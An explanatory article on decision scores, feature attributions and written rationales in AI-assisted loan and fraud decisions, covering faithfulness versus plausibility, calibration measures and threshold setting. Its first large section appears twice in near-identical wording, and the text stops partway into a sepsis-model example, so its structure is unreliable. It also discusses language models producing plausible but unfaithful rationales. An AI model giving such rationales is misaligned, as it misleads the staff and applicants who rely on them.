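# Decision scores, feature attributions and written rationales: what each tells the deployer of an AI system, and how each can mislead

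## What a deployer sees: a score, feature attributions and a written rationale

Many organisations use artificial intelligence to help decide individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, how to treat a patient, which card payments to block or whom to interview for a job. The member of staff handling the case usually sees one or more of three things alongside the system's output. A decision score is a number for the case, such as an estimated probability. Feature attributions list the inputs that moved the output, with a signed number for each input's contribution. A written rationale is a short text that gives reasons in ordinary language. People call all three "explanations", but each gives different information, and a reader who mistakes one for another can become confident about something nobody has checked.

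Three parties have a stake in such a decision. The provider develops and supplies the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority, including the staff who act on its output. The affected person is the person the decision is about. Provider and deployer are also terms in EU law. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, allows one organisation to be both, so a bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

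Many deployers buy their systems instead, and then know less about them. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The firms attributed their partial understanding largely to third-party models, which made up a third of all AI uses. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, puts the third-party share in the 2026 edition at 39% of AI systems, and 53% of the systems with the highest stakes for the firm. The increase is a rough guide at best, because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between editions, as The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out.

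In the 2024 survey, 81% of the firms using AI applied at least one explanation method. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which the survey describes as a general ranking of a model's inputs, and SHAP (64%), a family of methods that divides an output among its inputs. Even an accurate general ranking can give a loan officer little information about a particular applicant, because an input that matters a great deal across all customers may have played no part in that applicant's score.

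### What the deployer has to decide

A loan officer who receives a recommendation can accept it, override it, seek more information, or give someone else reasons for it. Similarly, a clinician can follow the suggested treatment, choose another, order a further test, or explain the choice to the patient.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a fraud review system at a large online merchant that gave every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approved transactions below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejected those above 617, about 3%. Human analysts reviewed those in between, along with some transactions that other rules had flagged. An analyst saw the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet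 connection and the card's history, and then had to allow the payment, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

If the analyst allows a fraudulent payment, the merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. If she rejects an honest one, the merchant may lose the sale and perhaps the customer. Escalation is much more likely to end in the right decision, but it takes far more time. So an analyst looking at a middling score also wants to know whether the model has missed something in the case, and whether finding out is worth the extra time. Such arrangements are common in finance. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) notes that institutions rarely turn a fraud score into a decision through a single threshold.

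Explaining a decision to someone else is a separate task, and what it requires depends on the audience. *What goes into an explanation?*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes between staff who must relay reasons to an affected person, the affected people themselves, and auditors or outside reviewers. An applicant may want grounds for a challenge or advice on what to change before applying again, while an auditor may want to see how the lender tested the model. A member of the Bank of England's AI Consortium suggested separate approaches to explainability for developers and deployers, since the two might face different challenges (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

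### One loan decision, three explanations

Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant's risk of default (failing to repay) using only two facts. One is whether the applicant has high card utilisation, meaning they have borrowed a large share of their credit limit. The other is whether they recently missed a payment. The lender declines anyone whose score is at or above a threshold of 0.12.

| | No recent missed payment | Recent missed payment |
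|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation not high | 0.04: approve | 0.10: approve |
| High card utilisation | 0.06: approve | 0.18: decline |

These four numbers fully describe the model's behaviour. Real credit models have too many inputs to list every output, but anyone can check an explanation of this small model against its four outputs.

The applicant has high credit utilisation and a recent missed payment, and the lender declines the application. The loan officer might see these three explanations.

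| Type | What the screen shows | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision score | Risk 0.18 | How likely is the outcome? |
| Feature attributions | Missed payment +0.09; high utilisation +0.05 | Which inputs moved the output? |
| Rationale summary | "We declined this application because the applicant uses most of her available credit and recently missed a payment. Together these point to a risk above our limit." | What reasons are offered? |

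The score estimates the probability of an event outside the model, the applicant's default. If it is well calibrated, about 18 in every 100 applicants who score 0.18 will default. The score doesn't show what produced it, because an applicant with a quite different history, under a model with more inputs, could also score 0.18.

The attributions describe how the model's score for this applicant differs from its score for a reference input, here an applicant with neither fact and a risk of 0.04. A rule from cooperative game theory divides the difference of 0.14 between the two facts. The +0.09 that an officer reads beside the missed payment is that fact's share of the difference, and it does not show that missed payments cause defaults or that 0.18 is an accurate estimate. The contributions also do not fully explain the decline, because the model produced only the score and the lender's own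 rule turned it into a refusal. A lender with a threshold of 0.20 would have approved the same applicant on the same score and contributions.

The rationale gives reasons for the decision and is the easiest of the three to pass on to the applicant, but it is also the least closely connected to the model. A member of staff, a template, or a language model working from the score and the attributions may have produced it. If a language model made the decision, it may have written the reasons too. The reader cannot tell from the wording how the text was produced. The ICO uses "rationale explanation" more broadly, for everything that helps explain why a decision was reached, including which inputs were most significant, so a lender's attributions could form part of a rationale in the ICO's sense.

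The three displays agree in the loan example, but they can also conflict. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a payment that a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, gave a fraud probability of 0.677. The two largest SHAP contributions also pointed towards fraud. They came from the opening balance of the receiving account and a second model's measure of how unusual the payment was. An AI agent then investigated the case and wrote a rationale. It described the score as the strongest piece of evidence and said the receiving account's nine senders could be suspicious, but concluded that the payment was not fraud because the nearest legitimate case on file was closer to it than the nearest fraudulent one.

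A fixed rule sent that payment to a human reviewer because the agent had disagreed with a score above 0.65. The agent could have escalated the case itself, but it never did so in the study's 60 investigations. The attributions and the rationale explain different outputs: the attributions divide the classifier's score among the input features, while the rationale is the agent's defense of its own verdict. This matters to the reviewer because anyone who read the rationale as an explanation of the score would think the classifier had reached the opposite conclusion.

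### Correct, faithful and plausible

A written rationale that reads sensibly may not describe how the model worked, and even if it does, the decision may be wrong. A loan officer can go from finding the rationale sensible to trusting the decision without noticing either assumption.

Here, a decision is correct if the lender would have made the same one knowing how the loan would turn out. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what determined the output, and plausible to the degree that it seems reasonable to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, separate decision accuracy from explanation accuracy because a system can reach a wrong answer and still describe exactly how it got there. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards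 Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which they found many researchers conflated. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) covers all three concepts, defining plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is, regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was correct.

The loan model can supply a case of each property without the other two.

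Suppose the applicant would have defaulted, but a software fault has matched the contributions to the wrong column names, so the screen lists the length of her surname as the reason for the decision. The decision is correct, but no loan officer would believe the explanation, which is false because the model never received her surname.

Or suppose that she would have repaid in full, and that the screen shows how much her high utilisation added to the risk with the rest of her file unchanged, which was 0.08. The officer remembers an applicant that morning with high utilisation and no missed payments, for whom the figure was 0.02, and concludes that the system is broken. Both figures are faithful, because high utilisation raises the risk from 0.04 to 0.06 for someone with a clean payment record and from 0.10 to 0.18 for someone without one. The officer has disbelieved a true explanation of a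 decision that was wrong, since she would have repaid.

Finally, suppose again that the applicant would have repaid, and that the rationale reads, "The applicant's income does not support the repayments." The model has no information about income, so this sentence is merely plausible, even though an experienced officer might have written it.

The last of these failures is the hardest to catch. A deployer who saw the surname would probably call the IT department, but the sentence about income would go into the file and perhaps into a letter to the applicant, who might then spend a year trying to raise her income. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal,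 Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) see the same danger in medicine, where a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation unchecked may choose the wrong treatment. They also argue that language models are especially prone to produce such explanations. Training on a vast body of human writing and then on human feedback teaches these models, at both stages, what a convincing reason sounds like.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful readers cannot learn to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Asking staff whether the reasons look right therefore measures plausibility. Better results with an explanation don't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks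 when it is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights because they would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would bear no relation to how the system reached its answers.

Researchers instead test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by removing the inputs an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and it describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for the intended use, given the kind of model and case.

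If 0.18 is a well-calibrated risk of default, about 82 of every 100 applicants with that score would have repaid, and by the definition of correctness above, the lender was wrong to decline each of those 82. The rule may still be sensible, because a default can cost a lender far more than a repaid loan earns. The lender can check the rule directly, but it cannot tell which refusals were mistakes, because someone who never received the loan can neither repay it nor default.

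### Other kinds of explanation

Scores, attributions and rationales are the common displays, but a deployer may also see example-based or counterfactual explanations. An example-based explanation compares the case with similar past ones, as the fraud agent did when it compared distances to earlier payments. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it if the income had been £45,000.

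Several counterfactuals can hold for one decision, and the worked example has two. The applicant's risk would be 0.06 without the missed payment and 0.10 without the high utilisation, both below the threshold. The attributions rank the missed payment well above utilisation, but that ranking is a poor guide for an applicant who wants the loan, since she can pay down a card within months and cannot undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues make the related point that a counterfactual's usefulness depends partly on how easily the input can change.

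## What a deployer sees: a score, feature attributions and a written rationale

Many organisations use artificial intelligence to help decide individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, how to treat a patient, which card payments to block or whom to interview for a job. Staff handling a case usually see one or more of three things alongside the system's output. A decision score is a number for the case, such as an estimated probability. Feature attributions list the inputs that moved the output and give each a positive or negative contribution. A rationale summary is a short text that gives reasons in ordinary language. People call all three of these "explanations", but they contain different information, and a reader who mistakes one for another can become confident about something that nobody has checked.

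Three parties have a stake in such a decision. The provider develops and supplies the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority, including the staff who act on its output. The affected person is the person the decision is about. EU law also uses the terms "provider" and "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, allows one organisation to hold both roles, so a bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

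Many deployers instead buy their systems, and know less about them as a result. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The firms attributed their partial understanding largely to third-party models, which made up a third of all AI uses. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of the next edition, puts the third-party share at 39% of AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material to their business. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between editions, so the measured increase is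 approximate at best.

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms using AI applied at least one explanation method. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which the survey describes as a general ranking of a model's inputs, and SHAP (64%), a family of methods that divides an output among its inputs. A loan officer can learn little about a particular applicant from a general ranking, even an accurate one, because an input that matters a lot across all customers may have had no effect on that applicant's score.

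### What the deployer has to decide

A loan officer who receives a recommendation can accept it, override it, seek more information, or explain it to someone else. A clinician can similarly follow the suggested treatment, choose another, order a further test, or explain the choice to the patient.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud review at a large online merchant, whose system gave every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approved transactions that scored below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejected those above 617, about 3%. Human analysts reviewed those in between, along with some transactions that other rules had flagged. An analyst saw the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet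 connection and the card's history, and then had to approve the payment, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

If the analyst allows a fraudulent payment, the merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. If she rejects an honest one, the merchant may lose the sale and perhaps the customer. Escalating the case is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but it takes far more time. So an analyst looking at a middling score also wants to know whether the model has missed something in this case, and whether finding out is worth the time. Such arrangements are common in finance. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) notes that institutions rarely turn a fraud score into a decision through a single threshold.

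Giving reasons to someone else is a separate task, and what it requires depends on the audience. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists several audiences: staff who must relay reasons to an affected person, the affected people themselves, and auditors or outside reviewers. An applicant may want grounds for a challenge, or advice on what to change before applying again. An auditor may want to see how the lender tested the model. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a UK forum on AI in finance, record one member's suggestion that developers and deployers take separate approaches to explainability because they might face different challenges.

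### One loan decision, three explanations

A hypothetical lender uses a model whose only two inputs are high card utilisation, meaning that the applicant has already borrowed a large share of their credit limit, and a recent missed payment. The model's score is its estimate of the risk that the applicant will default, or fail to repay. The lender declines anyone whose score is at or above its threshold of 0.12.

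| | No recent missed payment | Recent missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation not high | 0.04: approve | 0.10: approve |
| High card utilisation | 0.06: approve | 0.18: decline |

These four numbers describe the model's behaviour completely. Real credit models have too many inputs for anyone to write out every output, but with a model this small, anyone can check an explanation against all four.

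The applicant has high credit utilisation and a recent missed payment, and the lender declines the application. The loan officer might see these three explanations.

| Type | What the screen shows | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision score | Risk 0.18 | How likely is the outcome? |
| Feature attributions | Missed payment +0.09; high utilisation +0.05 | Which inputs moved the output? |
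| Rationale summary | "We declined this application because the applicant uses most of her available credit and recently missed a payment. Together these point to a risk above our limit." | What are the stated reasons? |

The score of 0.18 estimates how likely the applicant is to default. If it is well calibrated, about 18 in every 100 applicants who receive it will default. The score does not show how the model produced it. An applicant with a quite different history, scored by a model with more inputs, could also receive 0.18.

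The attributions describe how the model's score for this applicant differs from its score for a reference input, here an applicant with neither fact and a risk of 0.04. A rule from cooperative game theory splits the difference of 0.14 into a contribution for each fact. An officer who reads +0.09 beside the missed payment learns how much of the difference the method assigned to it, but not whether missed payments cause defaults or whether 0.18 is an accurate estimate. The contributions also don't fully explain the decline, because the lender's own rule turned the score of 0.18 into a refusal. A lender with a threshold of 0.20 would have approved the same applicant on the same score.

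The rationale gives reasons for the decision. It is the easiest of the three to pass on to the applicant, but it has the loosest connection to the model. A member of staff may have written it, or it may come from a template or from a language model working from the score and the attributions. If a language model made the decision, it may also have written the reasons. The reader cannot tell from the wording who or what wrote it. The ICO uses "rationale explanation" more broadly, for everything that bears on why a decision came out as it did, including which inputs were most significant, so a lender's attributions could be part of a rationale in that sense.

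The score, feature attributions and rationale all point the same way in the loan example, but they can conflict. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a payment to which a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, gave a fraud probability of 0.677. The two largest SHAP contributions also pointed towards fraud. They came from the receiving account's opening balance and a second model's measure of how unusual the payment was. An AI agent then investigated the case and wrote a rationale. The agent called the score the strongest evidence and said the receiving account's nine senders could be suspicious, but it concluded that the payment was not fraud because the nearest legitimate case on file was closer to it than the nearest fraudulent one.

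A fixed rule sent that payment to a human reviewer because the agent had disagreed with a score above 0.65. The agent could also escalate cases itself, but it never did so in the study's 60 investigations. The reviewer needs to notice that the attributions divide the classifier's score among the input features, while the rationale justifies the agent's verdict. Someone who read the rationale as an account of the classifier would take the classifier's output to be the opposite of what it was.

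### Correct, faithful and plausible

A sensible written rationale does not show that the model worked the way the rationale describes. Even if the model did work that way, that would not show that its decision is probably right. A loan officer can make both inferences without noticing.

Here, a decision is correct if the lender would have made the same one knowing how the loan would turn out. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the output, and plausible to the degree that it seems reasonable to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, separate decision accuracy from explanation accuracy, because a system can reach a wrong answer and describe exactly how it got there. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards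 Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility and found that many researchers conflated the two. Later work on language models, such as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses the same two terms. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) discusses all three properties and defines plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

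The loan model can supply a case of each property without the other two.

Suppose the applicant would have defaulted, but a software fault has matched the contributions to the wrong column names, so the screen shows the length of her surname as the reason for the decision. The decision is correct, but no loan officer would believe the explanation, which is false because her surname was not an input to the model.

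Or suppose that she would have repaid in full, and the screen shows that her high utilisation added 0.08 to her risk, with the rest of her file unchanged. The officer remembers an applicant that morning with high utilisation and no missed payments, for whom the figure was 0.02, and decides that the system must be broken. But both figures are faithful, because high utilisation raises the risk from 0.04 to 0.06 for someone with a clean payment record and from 0.10 to 0.18 for someone without one. The officer has found a true explanation implausible, and the decision it explains was still wrong, because she would have repaid.

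Finally, suppose again that she would have repaid, and that the rationale reads: "The applicant's income does not support the repayments." This is plausible, and an experienced officer might have written it, but it cannot explain the model's score because the model has no information about income.

The last of these failures is the hardest to catch. The deployer would report the surname to the IT department, but would put the sentence about income in the file and perhaps in a letter to the applicant, who might then spend a year trying to raise her income. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*,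 see the same danger in medicine, where a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation unchecked may choose the wrong treatment. They also argue that the way developers train language models favours plausibility over faithfulness. Training on human writing and then on human feedback both teach the models what a convincing reason sounds like.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful readers can't be relied on to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Asking staff whether the reasons look right therefore measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Better user performance doesn't establish faithfulness either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights because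 the nicer-looking ones would accompany the right answers, but the highlights would bear no relation to how the system reached those answers.

Researchers instead test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by removing the inputs marked as important in an explanation and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and calls this an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a particular use, kind of model and kind of case.

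If 0.18 is a well-calibrated risk, about 82 of every 100 applicants with that score would have repaid, and by the definition of correctness above, the lender was wrong to decline each of them. The rule may still be sensible, because a default can cost a lender far more than a repaid loan earns. But the lender can't tell which refusals were mistakes, because applicants who never received a loan can't repay it or default on it. Fraud teams have a related problem. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* notes that the outcomes that would show whether an action was right often arrive later.

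### Other kinds of explanation

Scores, attributions and rationales are the common displays, but there are others. An example-based explanation shows the case alongside similar past ones, as the fraud agent did when it compared distances to earlier payments. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it had the income been £45,000.

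Several counterfactuals can hold for one decision, and the worked example has two. The applicant's risk would be 0.06 without the missed payment and 0.10 without the high utilisation, both below the threshold. The attributions rank the missed payment well above utilisation, but that ranking is poor advice for an applicant who wants the loan, since she may be able to pay down a card within months and cannot undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues accordingly count the ease of changing an input among the things that make one counterfactual more useful than another. They also state explicitly that a counterfactual requires no knowledge of causes. Paying down the card would lower this applicant's score to 0.10 and get her the loan, but whether it would make her more likely to repay depends on her finances, and the model uses only two facts about those.

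## Decision scores: how the number is produced and when it misleads

The loan officer in the worked example sees a risk of 0.18. To produce that number, a model computed a raw output from the applicant's data, and someone at the provider or the lender may have converted the output into a probability. The lender then compared the probability with its threshold of 0.12 and declined the loan. Any of these steps can go wrong without the officer noticing, because the officer can't tell from the number alone whether it is well calibrated.

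### From raw output to probability

Many credit models are logistic regressions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The sum is the model's raw output, z, which can be any positive or negative number. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns z into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a raw output of −1.52 becomes 0.18.

Other models also produce numbers between 0 and 1, but these aren't necessarily probabilities. Defaults are fairly rare, so a developer might add extra copies of them to the training data to give the model more to learn from. The model's scores will then be higher than ordinary applicants' actual risk of default. Developers often correct such errors in a separate calibration step. They take past cases that weren't used in training, compare the model's scores with what happened, and fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities.

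Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))), where s is the model's output and a and b are chosen to best fit the past cases. Because it estimates only two numbers, it can work with few cases, but it fits badly if the true relationship has a different shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the output rises. Suppose a lender sorts its past loans by model output into four groups of equal size, and the default rates are 4%, 9%, 7% and 16%. The middle two rates are out of order, so isotonic regression merges those groups and assigns 8% to both. The method can fit any rising pattern, but it needs more data, because with few cases it also fits chance variation in the sample.

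Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can fix a model that ranks applicants badly, because Platt scaling normally keeps the model's order and isotonic regression at most creates ties.

### Probabilities, ranks, bands and confidence figures

A deployer may see the result in any of several forms, and they support different conclusions.

| Form | What the screen might show | What it supports, if accurate |
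|---|---|---|
| Probability | Risk 0.18 | About 18 in 100 such applicants will default |
| Rank | Riskier than 90% of applicants | Which applicants to examine first |
| Risk band | High | The score fell within a certain range |
| Confidence | 82% confident | Depends on what the figure refers to |

A rank shows how an applicant's risk compares with that of others, but not how likely the applicant is to default. The riskiest tenth of a very safe group of customers may be worth lending to even if the safest tenth of a risky group is not. A band is coarser still, since a "high" band from 0.12 to 0.30 treats applicants at 0.13 and 0.29 alike. A score's format does not show whether it is a probability. A fraud score between 0 and 1000 could be a probability multiplied by 1000, or it could only rank payments by risk.

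Confidence figures are the easiest to misread. In many classifiers, "confidence" means the model's estimated probability of the more likely outcome. For an applicant with a default risk of 0.18, the confidence is 0.82, which is the probability of repayment. If a screen showed "82% confidence" next to "decline", many officers would think that default was nearly certain.

### Measuring calibration

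Let Y be 1 if an applicant defaults and 0 if she repays, and let S be her score. The score is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every value s that the model produces.

In words, among applicants who score s, the share who default is s. This is a property of a score in a particular population, so no single outcome can confirm or refute it.

A common measure of the quality of probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y:

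Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The loan applicant contributes 0.0324 if she repays and 0.6724 if she defaults. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting what they really believe.

Even perfectly calibrated scores usually have a Brier score above zero, because nobody can foresee every outcome. If a group of applicants all score 0.18 and exactly 18% of them default, the group's Brier score is 0.1476. A Brier score therefore means little without a baseline. One simple baseline is to give everybody the base rate b, the share of the population that defaults, which produces a Brier score of b(1 − b).

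A model can rank applicants usefully and still give poor probabilities. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested credit models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. A logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.162. If the test cases had the same default rate, giving every applicant a risk of 0.152 would have scored about 0.129, which is better. The model still ranked applicants better than chance. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter scores higher than a randomly chosen repayer, was 0.734, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Recalibration might well fix the probabilities.

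Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. An analyst sorts the cases into B bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score p̄ and the observed rate ȳ, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

The ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn. In the loan example, scores of 0.04 and 0.06 would both fall in a bin running from 0 to 0.10. Suppose the model had the two groups the wrong way round, and 6% of borrowers scored 0.04 defaulted but only 4% of those scored 0.06. If the groups were the same size, the errors would cancel out and the bin would add nothing to the ECE. A useless model can also have an ECE of zero, because giving everyone the base rate is enough to achieve it.

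### Where the threshold comes from

The lender's threshold of 0.12 follows from what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose it gains G = 600 when a borrower repays, loses L = 4,400 when one defaults, and neither gains nor loses by declining. Approving an applicant with risk p then brings an average profit of

(1 − p)G − pL

which is positive when p < G/(G + L). Here that is 600/5,000, or 0.12. At a risk of 0.10 the lender expects to make 100 on the loan, and at 0.18 it expects to lose 300. A lender that lost only 2,400 on each default, perhaps because it held collateral, would have a threshold of 0.20.

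The calculation works only if the score is a calibrated probability, because a rank can't be weighed against money. A rank is enough when the deployer has fixed capacity, as when a fraud team can investigate 100 payments a day and wants the 100 most suspicious. A single threshold is only an approximation when loans differ in size, because G and L vary with loan size.

The lender's formula also leaves out the loss to an applicant who would have repaid but is declined. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the threshold as the "inductive risk" that a decision maker accepts, and regard setting it as an ethical decision. They call a decision normatively correct if it matches the true outcome, and epistemically correct if it applies the threshold properly to the true probability given the applicant's data. If 0.18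 is the true risk, every decline at that score is epistemically correct, even when the applicant would have repaid.

### When the base rate changes

A score that was calibrated in one population may not be calibrated in another. Suppose that 8% of the borrowers in the training data defaulted, but that only 4% of this lender's customers do. If nothing else differs, the lender can correct the score using odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

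corrected odds = odds of the score × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old one)

A probability of 0.18 corresponds to odds of 0.18/0.82, or 0.2195. The base rates of 0.04 and 0.08 correspond to odds of 0.04/0.96 and 0.08/0.92, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.479. The corrected odds are 0.2195 × 0.479 = 0.105, which is a probability of 0.105/1.105, or about 0.095.

That is below 0.12, so the decline becomes an approval. The lender's expected loss of 300 on this applicant becomes an expected profit of roughly 125, although nothing about her or the model has changed. Later uses of the example keep 0.18 and assume that the lender's base rate matches the training data.

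"Nothing else differs" is a strong condition. It requires high card utilisation and missed payments to be as common among this lender's defaulters as among defaulters in the training data, and the same must hold for customers who repay. The condition would fail, for example, if the lender's customers often missed payments because of a fault in its direct-debit system. A missed payment would then be weaker evidence of financial trouble, and the lender would have to refit the model.

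The correction lowers every score but leaves the applicants in the same order, so a test of ranking alone would not reveal the error. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* contains a real example of good ranking with poor calibration. Researchers had developed two versions of a model to help recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in primary care. When they tested the versions on 440 patients from a Dutch teaching hospital, 37% of whom had sepsis, the AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.84. But sepsis was 1.4 times as common as one version predicted and 1.5 times as common as the other predicted.

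### Good on average, wrong for the case

A score can be well calibrated across all of a lender's applicants but badly calibrated for some of them. Suppose half of the applicants who score 0.18 are self-employed, of whom 10% default, and half are employees, of whom 26% default. The overall default rate is 18%, which matches the score. But the lender declines all of these self-employed applicants, even though their default rate is below its threshold.

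Common fairness measures don't detect this. Alcarva found that the logistic regression had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group, meaning its members got favourable decisions about two-thirds as often as other applicants. The equal-opportunity difference, which compares approval rates among people who would repay, was −0.165. Both measure decisions and errors, not whether a score of 0.18 means the same thing in both groups. If groups have different default rates, even a score calibrated in each group will generally lead to different approval and error rates, so a lender that cares about calibration as well as these rates has to measure both.

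A score can also mislead because the model learns to predict whatever its developers recorded. If a lender records a default whenever a borrower falls 90 days behind, the score estimates the chance of falling 90 days behind, and a borrower who then pays in full still counts as a defaulter. A calibration test that uses the same records can show only that the score matches them, so someone has to judge separately whether the records match what the deployer cares about.

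The officer can also see the same 0.18 for two applicants when one score rests on much more evidence than the other. If 900 out of 5,000 similar past borrowers defaulted, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 17% to 19%. If 9 out of 50 did, it runs from about 10% to 31%, which includes risks on both sides of the threshold. Past borrowers provide even less evidence that the score is right for an out-of-distribution case, one unlike the data on which the developers trained and tested the model. An example is an applicant who has just moved from abroad and has no local credit history. Most models will still produce a score for her.

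Finally, the score may depend on arbitrary choices by the developer. Many models can fit the same data about equally well overall and still disagree about a particular person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the group of equally good models a Rashomon set. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that some choices that distinguish these models, such as the seed for a random-number generator, have nothing to do with credit.

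Freiesleben and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much models disagree about one person. Suppose a provider trains ten equally good models, and seven would decline the applicant while three would approve her. Three of the models are wrong if her true risk calls for a decline, and seven are wrong if it calls for an approval. A lender that picked one of the ten at random would therefore have at least a 30% chance of making the wrong decision, provided that her data are accurate and the lender has no good reason to prefer one model. Freiesleben and colleagues regard such disagreement as a ground for contesting the decision. Agreement is less informative, because ten models trained on the same faulty records can all be wrong.

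How much the models disagree also matters. If all ten scores lie between 0.11 and 0.13, the lender's expected result is between a profit of 50 and a loss of 50, so it has little at stake, though the applicant may have a great deal. If the scores range from 0.05 to 0.40, the data don't establish how risky she is, and showing the officer a single score of 0.18 hides that.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

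A sepsis score used at hundreds of US hospitals had several of these problems. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hospitals used the score to alert staff to patients who might be developing sepsis.

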